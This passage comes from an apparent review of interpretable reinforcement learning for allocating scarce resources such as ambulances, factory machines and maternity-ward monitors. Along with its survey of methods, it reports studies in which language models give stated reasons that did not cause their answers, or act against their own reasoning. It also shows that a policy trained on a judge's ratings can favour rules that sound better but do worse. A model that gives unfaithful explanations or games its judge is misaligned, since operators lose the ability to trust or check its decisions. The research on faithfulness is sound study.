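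The second half of the network is still a black box. The dispatcher can see that it received "19 minutes" and chose North, but not how it weighed that fact against the others. Experiments can reveal some of this. In the tag game, setting the range concept to "close enough" made a robot much more likely to tag, and giving both defenders the same target reduced their wins. A residual makes the problem worse because nobody can correct its unnamed numbers. The soft version lost all 20 games on the real robots, even with its three named concepts corrected.

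### Concepts that nobody named

Someone has to choose the concepts and supply their true values for training. *Concept Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still trains its concepts on supplied labels, but uses them to divide credit for the team's result among the agents. In *Escaping Local Views* (2026), Sun, Sun and colleagues remove the need for a person to choose or label the concepts. Their system, ELV, learns its own concepts during training, and each agent compresses what it has observed into a set of them. ELV then combines all the agents' concepts into a summary of the whole situation and uses it to weight each concept.

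ELV performed well compared with other methods in a food-collecting game and in battles from the video game StarCraft, where it won more than 90% of the time on one very hard map. On complex maps, it did much worse with 8 concepts than with 24.

The researchers worked out what the concepts meant only after training, by measuring which observed features each concept helped to reconstruct and matching each feature to one concept. In one run, concept 9 corresponded to a particular enemy unit, and the concept's value jumped as the team began a counter-attack. That is useful to an engineer, but the label "enemy unit" is a post hoc explanation, and concept 9 could have a different meaning in another training run. An operator also can't correct a concept as the dispatcher corrected the 7 minutes, because there is no agreed true value to enter.

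Another option is to use the original inputs as the concepts, if people can already understand them. Nowosadko, Ruggeri and Terra (2025), in *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation*, did this for three simulated phones that share three base stations. Each phone runs its own copy of the policy and decides when to connect or disconnect. The policy scores each action with a weighted sum:

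score = w₁(x) × x₁ + … + w₁₃(x) × x₁₃ + constant

The x values are 13 facts, such as signal strength and the number of phones at each station. A person can see how many points each fact contributed to the decision. On this small allocation task, the readable sum performed about as well as an ordinary network. Its average return was 1.81 without the constant and 1.78 with it, compared with 1.80 for the ordinary network and 1.43 for the best hand-written method in use.

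However, the weights depend on x, and a neural network with three layers of 256 units recalculates them for every decision. A strong signal may add points now and subtract them a minute later, and the sum does not show why. Nowosadko and colleagues were able to make the explanations steadier by training the weights to change more slowly, but the return fell as they enforced this more strongly.

### A program that chooses the rule

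*Scheduling That Speaks* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) replaces the entire policy network with a short program for factory scheduling, where the limited resource is machine time. Each job is a series of operations that must run in order on particular machines, and the goal is to finish the last job as early as possible. The task resembles scheduling operating rooms, with one central decision-maker instead of a team.

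Their method, ProRL, builds on simple dispatching rules that factories already use, such as "shortest operation first". Before each assignment, a program looks at the state of the factory and chooses one of five such rules. This is one of the programs it found, with the rules written out in words:

```
if 1.00 + 0.79 LD - 0.84 AM + 1.20 AO - 0.84 JD - 1.84 ST > 0:
    choose the job with the most work remaining
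else if -1.11 - 0.24 LD + 1.66 AM + 1.35 AO - 1.98 JD + 1.46 ST > 0:
    choose the job with the fewest operations remaining
else:
    choose the shortest operation
```

AM is the share of machines that are free, and AO is the share of operations that are available. LD measures the balance of machine loads, JD the balance of the jobs' remaining times, and ST the balance of the shortest remaining operations.

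The program favours the job with the most work left, especially when many operations are available and few machines are free. If the first total is too low, it picks jobs that are nearly finished, as long as enough machines are free and enough operations are available. Otherwise it picks the quickest operation.

Anyone can check a decision with a calculator. Suppose LD is 0.2, AM 0.5, AO 0.3, JD 0.4 and ST 0.6. The first total is −0.34, so the program moves on to the second. That total is 0.16, so the program chooses the job with the fewest operations remaining. If ST were 0.3, the first total would be 0.21 and the program would choose the job with the most work remaining.

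The plain-language version leaves out all three balance measures, although ST and JD have the largest weights in the two tests. So even this short program is hard to put into words without losing information. Hu and colleagues themselves asked a language model to write explanations of it.

To find a program, ProRL starts with a random one and makes several altered copies, for example by replacing a rule or adding a test. It then tunes the numbers in each copy by running it and using the results to pick the most promising values to try next. The best program becomes the starting point for the next round.

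The table shows how much longer each method's schedules took than the best known ones, averaged over problems of the same size. If the best known schedule takes 1,000 minutes, a schedule with a 9.1% gap takes 1,091 minutes.

| Jobs × machines | Best single rule | Network that chooses rules | ProRL program | Neural scheduler that samples many schedules | Optimiser, one hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
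| 15 × 15 | 17.7% | 17.0% | 9.1% | 6.5% | 0.02% |
| 50 × 20 | 16.6% | 16.7% | 7.1% | 7.6% | 2.8% |
| 100 × 20 | 7.7% | 7.1% | 1.0% | 2.1% | 3.9% |

The programs clearly beat the network trained to choose among the same dispatching rules with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. A network given the same measurements could closely imitate any of these programs, so it did worse mostly because training failed to find a policy as good. Hu and colleagues think PPO did poorly because the reward arrives only when the last job is finished, which makes it hard to judge earlier choices. ProRL needs only the final result, and after 100 trial schedules it was already ahead of the network, which had trained on 10,000.

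ProRL's scores come from searching for a new program for each list of jobs and then testing it on that same list. A factory can do this if it knows tomorrow's jobs. An ambulance service doesn't know tomorrow's calls in advance, so it would need a program that also works on days it wasn't built for, and these scores don't measure that.

Hu and colleagues limited their programs to a depth of 4 because large ones are hard to understand. They also derive a bound on the return that a program of depth *d* gives up:

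loss ≤ (L_V + L_Q) ÷ (1 − γ) × cᵈ

L_V and L_Q limit how sharply the value of a situation can change when the situation changes slightly. The proof assumes that every test shrinks the range of situations in each branch, measured from corner to corner, to at most c times its former size, where c is below 1. With five measurements, halving the range of one shrinks the corner-to-corner distance by only about 8%, and halving four shrinks it by 37%. With c = 0.5, by contrast, four tests would divide the bound by 16. The guarantee therefore improves much more slowly with depth than the formula suggests, so the case for short programs depends on the experiments.

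### Code that people can read but not predict

Language models can now write such programs without a special-purpose language. In *LLM-Guided Heuristic Design from Simulation Traces* (2026), a language model repeatedly rewrites the code that schedules machines and driverless vehicles in a simulated factory. The average score over many runs determines which version is kept, and a detailed record of one run helps the model identify what went wrong.

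Programs of this kind can be readable but hard to understand. *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (2025) examines programs that language models wrote to pack items into as few containers as possible. Earlier researchers had praised such programs as interpretable, but two well-known ones fail the study's stricter test, which is whether a user can correctly and efficiently predict what the method will do. One of them changes its behaviour at a threshold of 21, a number that appears nowhere in its code. A dispatcher could follow every line of a similar program for ambulances and still not know when it would leave North without cover.

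There are also versions for several agents. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to write policies for two-player games. In each round, the model receives the rules of the game and either the current opponents' code or a description of it, and writes a program to beat them. The researchers test the program, may ask the model to improve it, and add it to the pool of opponents. They evaluated the resulting policies against 43 hand-written programs in rock-paper-scissors matches of 1,000 throws. On average, the version with the best balance of average and worst-case results won about 160 more throws than it lost, while a standard neural method lost 109 more than it won. The neural method is a weak baseline, since throwing at random would have broken even. This shows that a language model can write competent game-playing code, but the game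 has only two players and no shared resource.

*RELIC* (2026) is closer to a team of agents, because a language model writes a separate program for each role in tasks such as project scheduling and coordinating different kinds of vehicles. To encourage compatibility, the search shares general principles between the programs instead of code, so their structures can differ completely. The finished programs contain redundant branches and constants that suit only one problem, and the paper warns that a plausible-looking line may contribute nothing.

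*Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) instead gives every agent the same program, with the agent's number as an input. For ambulances, such a program could contain a line like "if two vehicles are equally close to North, send the one with the lower number". The tree teams could not include such an explicit agreement because each tree was separate. The program also has access to the entire state, which a control room could provide. One shared program is probably the easiest way to make a team's plan readable, though someone still has to check that the code does what its comments describe.

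### A rule in plain English for every decision

Tec, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-Bottleneck Reinforcement Learning*, designed a system specifically for allocating scarce resources in public health. For each decision, it goes through these steps:

1. Software describes the current situation in words, and a language model writes a short paragraph about what matters.
2. The language model proposes five rules, such as "take a device from a patient with stable vital signs".
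3. Another program converts each rule into a list of 768 numbers. A small neural network compares these lists with the situation, gives each rule a probability, and draws one rule at random according to those probabilities.
4. The language model reads the chosen rule and the situation, and names an action.
5. The language model writes an explanation of one to three sentences.

The small network in the third step is an *attention network*, which learns how relevant each rule is to the situation and to the other rules. Only this network changes during training, not the language model, so training can run on a laptop while the language model runs on a remote server.

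After each decision, the language model also acts as a judge and answers three yes-or-no questions about the rule. Is the rule alone enough to infer the best action? Does it contain enough detail about the current situation? Is it compatible with the action taken? The attention network learns from the joint reward

joint reward = task reward + (number of yes answers) ÷ 3

and maximises its discounted sum over time, within the budget.

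Adding the two rewards can train a policy to choose a rule that sounds better but leads to a worse outcome. Suppose one rule leads to a task reward of 0.4 and gets one yes from the judge, while another leads to 0.1 and gets three. The joint rewards are 0.73 and 1.1, so the attention network learns to prefer the second rule, despite its worse outcome. Whether this happens in practice depends on the size of the task rewards and the weight the engineers give the judge.

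### Monitoring devices and heat warnings

In two of the three simulated tasks, a maternity ward has five devices that monitor vital signs after birth. A new mother arrives at every step and must receive a device. If none is free, the system must take one from another mother, who cannot get it back. When a device detects abnormal signs, staff respond 70% of the time, and the mother's condition then tends to improve. One version uses patient data from Mbarara in Uganda, and the other from a hospital in Boston. In the third task, a public health service can issue only a limited number of heat warnings per season. Warnings reduce hospital admissions, but less when issued in quick succession.

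Tec and colleagues ran each method with three random seeds for 2,000 steps. The language model was gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The system beat PPO on all three tasks. It also beat the same language model when it reasoned in words and chose actions without training.

The 2,000-step limit favours the rule system because its language model starts with the knowledge that a racing pulse is a bad sign, while PPO starts with only numbers and has to learn this from rewards. Given 100,000 steps, PPO did better than the rule system on both device tasks. Extra steps are easy to run in a simulator, so this is the better measure of the performance gap there. The 2,000-step result would matter more to a hospital that had to learn from real patients. On heat warnings, the rule system still did better than PPO after the longer training, but earlier research had already found that standard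 reinforcement learning does poorly on that task. The comparison also did not include a fixed rule such as "take the device from the mother whose signs have been normal for longest".

Two further comparisons on these tasks suggest that the design itself helps. Performance fell when the language model chose its own rule without the trained attention network, and when the network chose among free-form thoughts instead of structured rules.

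The researchers then asked 40 people to compare the rule system's explanations with the untrained language model's, without telling them which was which. Most preferred the rule system's explanations, particularly on the device task. Participants also reported fewer invented claims in them.

The preference may partly reflect better decisions rather than better explanations. In the paper's printed example, one of the five devices is free, and the instructions say to use a free device whenever there is one. One explanation defends using the free device, while the other defends taking a device from a patient. A reader who prefers the first may be choosing the correct action rather than judging the explanation, and we can't tell which from the answer. A fairer test would compare two explanations of the same action.

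### Is the rule really the reason?

The chosen rule is easy to read, but it is hard to see why the policy chose it. One of the paper's example rules for heat warnings is to warn when today's heat index is above last week's average. Another is to hold back after five or more warnings in two weeks, unless the index exceeds 100°F. Suppose the index is 99°F, last week's average was 95°F, and there have been five warnings in the past two weeks. The first rule leads to a warning and the second does not. Both rules are sensible, so the decision depends on which one is followed, and the attention network chooses between them by comparing lists of numbers that mean nothing to a health official.

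The language model also writes new rules for every decision. An official can read today's rule and the four that were not chosen, but has no fixed set of rules to approve before the summer or check for unfair patterns. In the terms of the first section, a person can follow part of one decision but not the policy.

A simpler selector would help somewhat. In *Joint Learning of Experiential Rules and Policies for Large Language Model Agents* (2026), each rule has a single usefulness score, and the highest-scoring rules go into the language model's instructions. People can see why a rule was included, but the language model still determines how the rules are combined. *Policy Learning with a Language Bottleneck* uses rules more loosely, to guide the training of a policy, and a rule may not fully describe that policy.

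Rules can also compete when they lead to the same action. Suppose one rule recommends a warning because today is hotter than last week, and another because tomorrow's forecast is above 98°F. Patients fare the same whichever rule is chosen, so training favours the one whose reason the language model judge scores higher.

An experiment by Tec and colleagues supports this concern. They removed the judge's score from the reward and trained the system on heat warnings for 5,000 steps. The task reward held steady or rose slightly, but the rules scored worse on the first two questions because they became less predictive of the best action and more generic. Better-rated rules therefore did not noticeably reduce performance, but the task reward alone did little to make the network choose informative ones. The researchers had to reward explanation quality separately, as rated by a judge.

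The judge answered yes every time to the third question, whether the rule was compatible with the action, so that question can't identify cases in which the language model chose an action without using the rule. Such cases are possible because the model also has the full description of the situation and its own earlier thoughts when it names an action. Unlike a later explanation, the rule can influence the decision because it comes before the action. An engineer could test whether it did by replacing the rule with its opposite and checking whether the action changes.

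Tests of this kind often catch language models giving the wrong reason. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a model that had to pick two shows from a list of 14. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* in 30 of 30 answers when the show was first in the list, but in only 4 of 30 when it was last. The model's reasoning had credited the show's fame. A list of five monitoring devices could cause the same error, so a hospital should check whether the system's choice changes when the devices are listed in a different order.

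A policy can make good decisions and still give unfaithful reasons for them. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tests medical advice from language models by deleting parts of the case description and checking whether the answer changes. It concludes that accuracy, consistent explanations and agreement between models are all misleading signs of faithfulness. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, looked inside language models and found that concepts that influenced the answer did not always appear in the written reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful only if it includes all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the decision, so a true but incomplete rule does not qualify.

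The link between reasoning and action can fail at different points. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) finds that language-model agents usually carry out the decisions they state, but often draw the wrong conclusion from their reasoning. In the rule system, that would mean a good rule followed by an action that doesn't fit it. In the same paper, the measured rate of mismatches between stated and actual decisions varied tenfold depending on how the researchers extracted the stated decision from the text.

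Engineers could force the system to obey its rules, which would ensure that the rules accurately described its behaviour. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) describes a test of this approach on a reinforcement learning agent. Software derived rules from the agent's behaviour and then blocked every action that broke them. Every 50 episodes, it derived the rules again from the new behaviour, which by then contained only permitted actions. Across eight training runs, the software never withdrew a rule, because it never collected the evidence that could have shown a rule to be wrong. The agent followed its rules, but researchers could not tell from its behaviour whether the rules were good.

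### One decision-maker or several

The rule system has one central decision-maker that chooses one rule and one action at a time, which suits a ward with five devices. If each ambulance had its own rule system, A and B could both follow the sensible rule "go to the district with no cover" and drive to North, as can happen with separately trained trees. A rule for the whole team, such as "the nearest ambulance covers North and the others stay", would avoid this.

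Researchers have begun to train teams of language models, but not yet with the same kind of rule bottleneck. In *LangMARL*, Yao, Da and colleagues (2026) use written feedback for credit assignment. After a group task, their system describes each agent's part in the result and revises that agent's written instructions accordingly. They report better performance and interpretability on several cooperative tasks. An engineer can read the feedback, but it is a language model's account of what caused the result, so it needs the same checks as any other explanation.

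Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026), in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, tested language-model teams on healthcare decisions. In a simulated clinic, agents representing patient intake, doctors and schedulers rated the importance of patients' waiting time, doctors' idle time and overtime. Their ratings differed by role at first, but three rounds of discussion could erase or reverse the differences. Averaging the ratings preserved the roles' separate influence. A transcript of the discussion might look like a reasoned compromise even though the agents no longer represented the people they were there for.

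In a second task, agents chose between ways of running an emergency department that differed in average waiting time and in the opening hours of a minor injuries unit. Their choices depended largely on which option came first. Knowing the waiting times and opening hours helped to predict new choices better than knowing the order alone in only two of the six combinations of language model and role tested. A hospital using these agents to set priorities could therefore get a different policy by swapping two paragraphs in the instructions. Boresta and colleagues recommend checking for such effects before any of the agents' preferences enter a scheduling system. Their checks can show whether the preferences are stable and sensible, but not whether real patients or doctors would share them.

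## Can explanations added afterwards make a black-box team understandable?

A service that already runs a trained team of networks may prefer to keep its networks unchanged rather than replace them with trees or rebuild them around named concepts. It can then add a post hoc explanation, if it can find one faithful enough to be useful.

### The case for keeping the network

Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue for explaining trained networks directly. They think policies designed to be simple are often too rigid for complex team tasks, perform worse, and fail to capture behaviour that emerges when many agents interact. Distillation takes a lot of computing and, in their view, scales poorly. Engineers can apply a post hoc method to almost any network, including one they cannot redesign.

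This is a position paper with no experiments of its own. The worry about scale is reasonable because the Ingolstadt trees controlled only seven intersections, but those trees did better than their networks.

Many of the tools that Poupart and colleagues recommend come from research on image and language models. One that suits teams is the *Shapley value*, which divides a team's result among its members. Suppose ambulance A alone would reach 10 patients in time, B alone would reach 6, and both together would reach 12. A adds 10 patients if it joins first and 12 − 6 = 6 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is the average, 8. B's is 4. An engineer could use these values to find an ambulance that contributes nothing, but they don't explain why an ambulance went where it did. Calculating them exactly also takes a lot of computation, since 26 ambulances can form about 67 million different teams.

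Poupart and colleagues acknowledge that post hoc methods often have little predictive power and that there is no known true explanation to compare their output with. They want better tests before anyone relies on these methods, and saliency maps show why such tests are needed.

### Where a network looks

A *saliency map* highlights the inputs that most affect a network's output. An engineer can make one by blurring or masking part of the input, running the network again and measuring how much its scores for the possible actions change. For an ambulance's network, the engineer could replace each input in turn with its average value.

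Suppose one network scores the move to North as

forecast for North + 0.1 × minutes to the nearest other ambulance

and a second network subtracts the last term instead of adding it. The nearest other ambulance is 12 minutes away, and the average is 7. Replacing 12 with 7 changes both scores by 0.5, so a map that shows only the size of each change looks the same for both networks. But the first network sends ambulances where cover is missing, and the second sends them where other ambulances already are. Showing the direction of the change would solve this case, but not one in which the effect of an input depends on several others.

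People also read more into these maps than they contain. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, studied an agent playing Breakout, a video game in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall. The saliency map was bright around a gap that let the ball through to the top rows, which seemed to confirm a popular belief that such agents learn to aim at gaps. If so, the bright area should move with the gap. The researchers mirrored the wall alone, and then the wall, ball and paddle together, but the pattern did not carry over to the new gap in either case.

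In 11 papers, they also found 46 claims about agents' behaviour that relied on saliency maps. Forty of these claims proposed an explanation of the behaviour, beyond describing where the agent was "looking", but only three came with further experimental evidence.

Atrey and colleagues studied single agents in old video games. Researchers have since tried to use saliency maps more systematically, as in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025). *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, reviews earlier work in which some saliency methods were insensitive to the network's parameters and several ranked inputs about as well as chance. Looking at a map is therefore still not enough to tell whether it is faithful, but a map can suggest what to test. If it highlights the forecast for North, an engineer can change that forecast in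 the simulator and see where the ambulances go.

### A plan for the whole team

Saliency maps usually explain one agent's decision at one moment. Wai, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *MEASE*, instead describe what a whole team does over an episode. Their method uses only the agents' recorded actions and never looks inside the networks. One of their tasks is a battle in the video game StarCraft II, where four tanks must defeat four enemies and reach a target. The method has five steps:

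1. Run the trained team 1,000 times and record who did what, and when.
2. Store similar events as one pattern and similar episodes as one memory. In the tank battle, 37,647 events became 8,012 event patterns and 48 episode memories.
3. Divide the episode into time intervals and average the stored actions within each.
4. Keep an action only if at least two agents take it in the same interval.
5. Merge neighbouring intervals that contain the same actions.

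The output is a short joint plan. For the tank battle it is as follows, with the researchers' interpretation on the right:

| Time steps | Actions | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Move west | Keep away from enemies |
| 4–6 | Some move south, others north | Spread out |
| 7–9 | Move west | Keep away from enemies |
| 10–12 | Move east | Advance |
| 13–30 | Attack enemy 1, then 4, 2 and 3 | Concentrate fire on one enemy at a time |

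Step 4 makes the plan short, but it would be a poor choice for stationing ambulances. If A goes to North, B to East and C to South, no two ambulances take the same action, so the method would delete all three moves. Engineers could lower the threshold to one agent, but this would make the plan longer.

Wai and colleagues tested whether the plan captures what matters by having the tanks follow it instead of their networks, in ten runs of 1,000 games. The tanks won 93.2% of games with the plan and 93.7% with the networks. (The paper's abstract gives the plan's performance as 93% of the networks', but it is over 99%.) When the researchers changed the plan so that the tanks moved west and north at step 4 instead of south and north, the tanks won 88.1% of games. When the tanks did not spread out at all, they won only 19.8%. Spreading out is therefore essential to the plan, which would be hard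 to guess from watching a few battles.

These figures appear to cover only the short tank battle, one of the study's four tasks. The results table doesn't include the task's name, but the altered steps match the plan for that battle. The paper reports no such test for the other three tasks, in which tanks pass through eight points in a longer battle, agents move through a barrier, and agents balance a ball on a platform.

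The plan specifies times but no conditions. For example, one instruction is to attack enemy 1 at step 13, wherever enemy 1 is. That can work in the short battle, which Wai and colleagues rate as having little randomness. In the barrier and ball tasks, objects start in random places, so a fixed list of moves would probably do much worse. Emergency calls are random too, so an ambulance plan that sent two vehicles to North at 2:15, regardless of who had called, would not be useful. Wai and colleagues suggest adding information about the situation in future work.

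They also asked 31 people to watch ten recorded battles, five short and five long, first without the explanation and then with it. On a scale from 1 to 5, the median ratings for the short battles were 3.9 for clarity and 3.8 for both usefulness and satisfaction. For the long battles, they were 4.0 for clarity, 3.9 for usefulness and 3.8 for satisfaction. People liked the explanations, but the study didn't test whether they understood the team any better. One question was whether the explanation was accurate, which viewers could judge only by comparing it with the video.

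### When, why not and what next?

An operator may want to ask about one task instead of reading a whole plan. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) presents a way to answer such questions for teams whose members act separately and have no shared clock. Each agent's record gives the order of its own tasks, but not whether they came before or after another agent's.

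Suppose three rescue robots leave these records:

- Robot 1 removed an obstacle, then rescued a victim.
- Robot 2 fought a fire, then rescued the same victim.
- Robot 3 checked the stairs.

The software combines them into a diagram with an arrow from each task to the next. Robots 1 and 2 share the rescue, so arrows lead to it from both the obstacle and the fire. No arrow connects the obstacle and the fire, because nobody knows which came first. The stairs are not connected to anything else. Boggess and colleagues prove that the diagram for an episode includes every agent's tasks and never contradicts the order in which each agent did them.

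The software then uses diagrams from many simulated episodes to answer three kinds of question. For "when" and "why not" questions, it looks for the shortest logical condition that separates cases where the agents did the task from cases where they did not. It uses "may" for anything whose order is unknown. In this example, the answers could be:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| When do robots 1 and 2 rescue the victim? | After the team removes the obstacle and fights the fire. It may also need to check the stairs. |
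| Why don't they rescue the victim when the team has only fought the fire? | The team must remove the obstacle first. It may also need to check the stairs. |
| What does the team do after removing the obstacle? | It rescues the victim. It may also fight the fire and check the stairs. |

These answers describe what usually happened, which is not always what the policy requires. If robot 2 always fights the fire first, the software may list this as a condition for the rescue, even if the robots would have rescued the victim with the fire still burning. Engineers would have to run the team in a building without a fire to find out.

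The summaries are small. For nine robots and seven tasks, a diagram has 8 points and about 8 arrows, whereas the comparison method draws a separate chart for each robot, with 534 points in total. However, those charts cover 100 episodes, while each diagram covers only one. All 100 episodes produced different diagrams, so an operator who studied one would know only one of at least 100 ways the team might act.

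The "may" answers can also become too vague to use. In a simulated warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, the answer to a "when" question contained 153 possible conditions and no certain ones. This reflects how little information the records contain about the order of events, but an operator couldn't do much with such an answer.

Boggess and colleagues tested both parts of their method on people recruited through university mailing lists, mostly in their twenties. In the first study, 20 people answered questions such as "Must task 1 always be completed before task 2?" On average, they got 4.25 out of 6 right with the new summaries and 3.1 with the separate charts, a statistically significant difference. However, they did not rate the new summaries significantly higher on six of seven measures, including understanding and trust.

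In the second study, 21 people used the answers to predict what robots would do. With the new method, they did better on all three kinds of question by more than two standard deviations, and they took no longer. They also rated the new method higher on all seven measures.

The design of the second study gave the new method an advantage. The older method analyses each robot separately, merges the results and lists only the conditions or tasks it treats as certain. For one question, people had to select every task that *could* come next, and they had little chance of getting it right if their explanation left out the uncertain tasks. The study therefore shows that people can read and use answers that include uncertainty, but not how much the wording or the diagrams helped. Neither study had a group that received no explanation, and nobody had to decide whether to follow or override the robots.

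Kitware's open-source toolkit *MIXTAPE* combines several kinds of explanation. It charts how a team trades off the different parts of its reward and groups agents by the activity inside their networks.

### Running the explanation instead

If an explanation is complete enough to run and performs as well as the network, a service could use it to make the decisions instead of the network. The explanation would then be the policy, as when a distilled tree replaces its network, so its faithfulness to the network would no longer matter.

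Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) tried this with real people in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*. In their game, four players depend on a common pool of up to 200 units. In each round, an allocator gives out units from the pool, and the players decide how many to return. Returned units grow by 40%. When shares are equal, players tend to keep what they get, and the pool soon runs out. When shares are proportional to what each player last returned, anyone who returns nothing receives nothing in all later rounds.

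The researchers trained a network to allocate the units and noticed that it shared more equally when the pool was fuller. They turned this into a rule that mixes equal and proportional shares:

weight on equal shares = (units in the pool ÷ 200)²²

With 190 units in the pool, the weight on equal shares is 0.32, and with 100 it is practically zero. In the first comparison, players' total earnings did not differ significantly between the rule and the network, and the rule produced more equal earnings. Players later earned somewhat more in total under a retrained network, but their earnings were again less equal. Players preferred the rule and found it fairer and easier to understand. The researchers had explained the rule to them but told them only the network's goal, so some of this preference may come from the better description.

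*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) uses a larger game with 50 simulated people. Each person is at the centre of a pool shared with their neighbours in a network, so the pools overlap. People can contribute to the pools or keep their resources, and they tend to copy neighbours who are doing better. Anyone whose resources fall too low cannot contribute. One central neural network, the planner, divides every pool, so the game has a single decision-maker for allocation rather than a team. The planner's reward is the average wealth of the population.

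Equal shares led to almost no cooperation, while proportional shares kept about half the population cooperating but left wealth very unequal. The planner did better than both, and the researchers approximated its decisions with a mixture:

share = w₁ × equal share + w₂ × proportional share + w₃ × self share

The proportional share depends on how much each person contributed to the pool. The self share gives everything to the person at its centre. The three weights add up to 1 and depend only on the average wealth of the pool's members, which the researchers divided into 14 levels. These are four of them, for networks in which everyone has the same number of neighbours:

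| Average wealth of members | Equal | Proportional | Self | Average difference from the planner's shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–17 | 40% | 55% | 4% | 7.0 percentage points |
| 24–53 | 1% | 99% | 0.3% | 0.3 points |
| 184–383 | 2% | 96% | 2% | 0.9 points |
| 440.6–441.4 | 12% | 87% | 1% | 0.1 points |

In a pool with five members, an equal share is 20%. A neighbour who contributed nothing gets 0.40 × 20%, or 8%, of a pool in the poorest group, but only 0.2% in the 24–53 group. The extra help in poor pools can keep people from falling below the level needed to contribute.

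Across 40,000 cases, the mixture's shares matched the planner's very closely, differing by an average of 0.7 percentage points. A service that checked only this overall average would miss that the match is worst in the poorest pools. The average difference there is 7 points, and a mistake could push someone out of the economy.

The weights are also less informative in rich pools. When everyone contributes about the same amount, equal and proportional shares are nearly identical, so the fitting program can't reliably distinguish them. The 12% weight on equal shares in the last row is therefore weak evidence that the planner favors equality more when people are rich.

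When Oin and colleagues ran the mixture in place of the planner, cooperation, wealth and inequality were similar as long as everyone had the same number of neighbours. The mixture did much worse on uneven networks. It left out the number of neighbours, which matters because well-connected people draw from more pools.

The researchers then let the weights depend on the number of neighbours too. A person with only two neighbours can now keep up to 47% of their own pool through the self share, while up to 32% of the weight goes to equal shares in pools around people with seven or more neighbours. The researchers tested this version on newly generated networks over 20,000 steps, instead of the 200 used in training. It kept cooperation high on all four kinds of network. The planner did not, and its results got worse over time on two of them.

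The new mixture's shares differed from the planner's by an average of 1.3 percentage points, and every difference is an error if the mixture is meant to explain the planner. As an allocation rule, however, the mixture is the better choice on these networks because it is steadier and easier to check. A person could look up the right one of its 46 sets of weights and work out any share by hand. It is unknown whether the mixture would work with real people, since the simulated people all copy their neighbours according to the same formula.

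### What the explanation leaves out

If an explanation performs worse than the network, the people who receive it need to know what is missing. The first mixture left out the number of neighbours, which the researchers could tell because they ran it on networks where that number varied. The tank plan does not respond to events.

The rescue diagrams and saliency maps can't be tested this way because they don't specify an action for each situation. Researchers can test whether these diagrams and maps help someone predict what the policy will do next. Boggess and colleagues tested this with people. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) uses a language model, which reads the explanation and predicts the policy's action in a new situation. This is cheaper than recruiting people, but a language model may understand an explanation that a dispatcher would not.

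An explanation that performs as well as the network on average may still leave out something important. Suppose a simple rule and a network both achieve an average response time of 5 minutes on ordinary nights. On one night in a hundred, the bridge to North is closed, and response times average 6 minutes with the network and 10 with the rule. Over all nights, the averages are 5.01 and 5.05 minutes, a difference of only 2.4 seconds. A service that tests both on nights when the bridge is closed will see the 4-minute difference. It can then add the bridge to the rule, or keep the network and warn dispatchers that the rule does not explain the network's decisions on those nights.

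## Do operators decide better when they can follow the recommendation?

People may like a readable policy, and even predict it well, without making better decisions. Suppose a dispatcher's screen shows an order to move ambulance A to North, together with the decision tree that produced it. Researchers could measure four outcomes:

- Liking: does she say that she trusts the system or prefers it to another?
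- Prediction: can she tell where it would send A if another ambulance became free near North?
- Error-catching: does she refuse the order when it is wrong and follow it when it is right?
- Joint results: do patients wait less when she and the system decide together than when either decides alone?

Tec and colleagues' survey measured only how much people liked rule explanations. The rescue-robot studies also measured how well people could predict the robots' behavior. Neither measured how well operators and the system decide together, which should matter most to a health service and depends heavily on operators catching the system's errors.

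### When an override helps

Suppose an adviser is right in 90 of 100 cases, each with two options, and an operator overrides 20 of its recommendations. Overriding a wrong recommendation fixes an error, and overriding a right one creates an error. If *k* of the adviser's 10 errors are among the 20 overrides, the number of right decisions is

90 + k − (20 − k) = 70 + 2k

| Errors among the 20 overrides | Good recommendations spoiled | Errors still followed | Right decisions |
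|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 8 | 74 |
| 6 | 14 | 4 | 82 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 90 |

An operator who overrides 20 recommendations at random will catch about two of the adviser's ten errors. If her 20 overrides caught all ten, she would only match the adviser's own score of 90, because she would also override ten correct recommendations. If she overrode only 12 and caught nine errors, the score would rise to 96.

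*Over-reliance* means following wrong recommendations, and *under-reliance* means overriding right ones. The same operator can do both. In the middle row, she follows four wrong recommendations and overrides 14 right ones. The joint score alone doesn't show this, since someone who accepts every recommendation without checking it also gets 90.

The more accurate a system's recommendations are, the harder it is for an operator to improve on them. Suppose an operator corrects 80% of wrong recommendations but also overrides 10% of right ones. If the system is right 70 times in 100, she fixes 24 errors and introduces 7, so the number of correct decisions rises to 87. If it is right 90 times in 100, she fixes 8 errors and introduces 9, so the number falls to 89.

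Counting errors is a simplification, because refusing an order to cross a closed bridge can save many minutes, while refusing one of two nearly equal waiting places loses almost no time. Still, the example shows that an explanation has to change which recommendations the operator overrides. Changing how many they override may not help.

### Liking a partner

Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) tested how people get on with different kinds of AI partner in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. They give each other a limited number of hints and try to play the cards in the right order, for a maximum score of 25.

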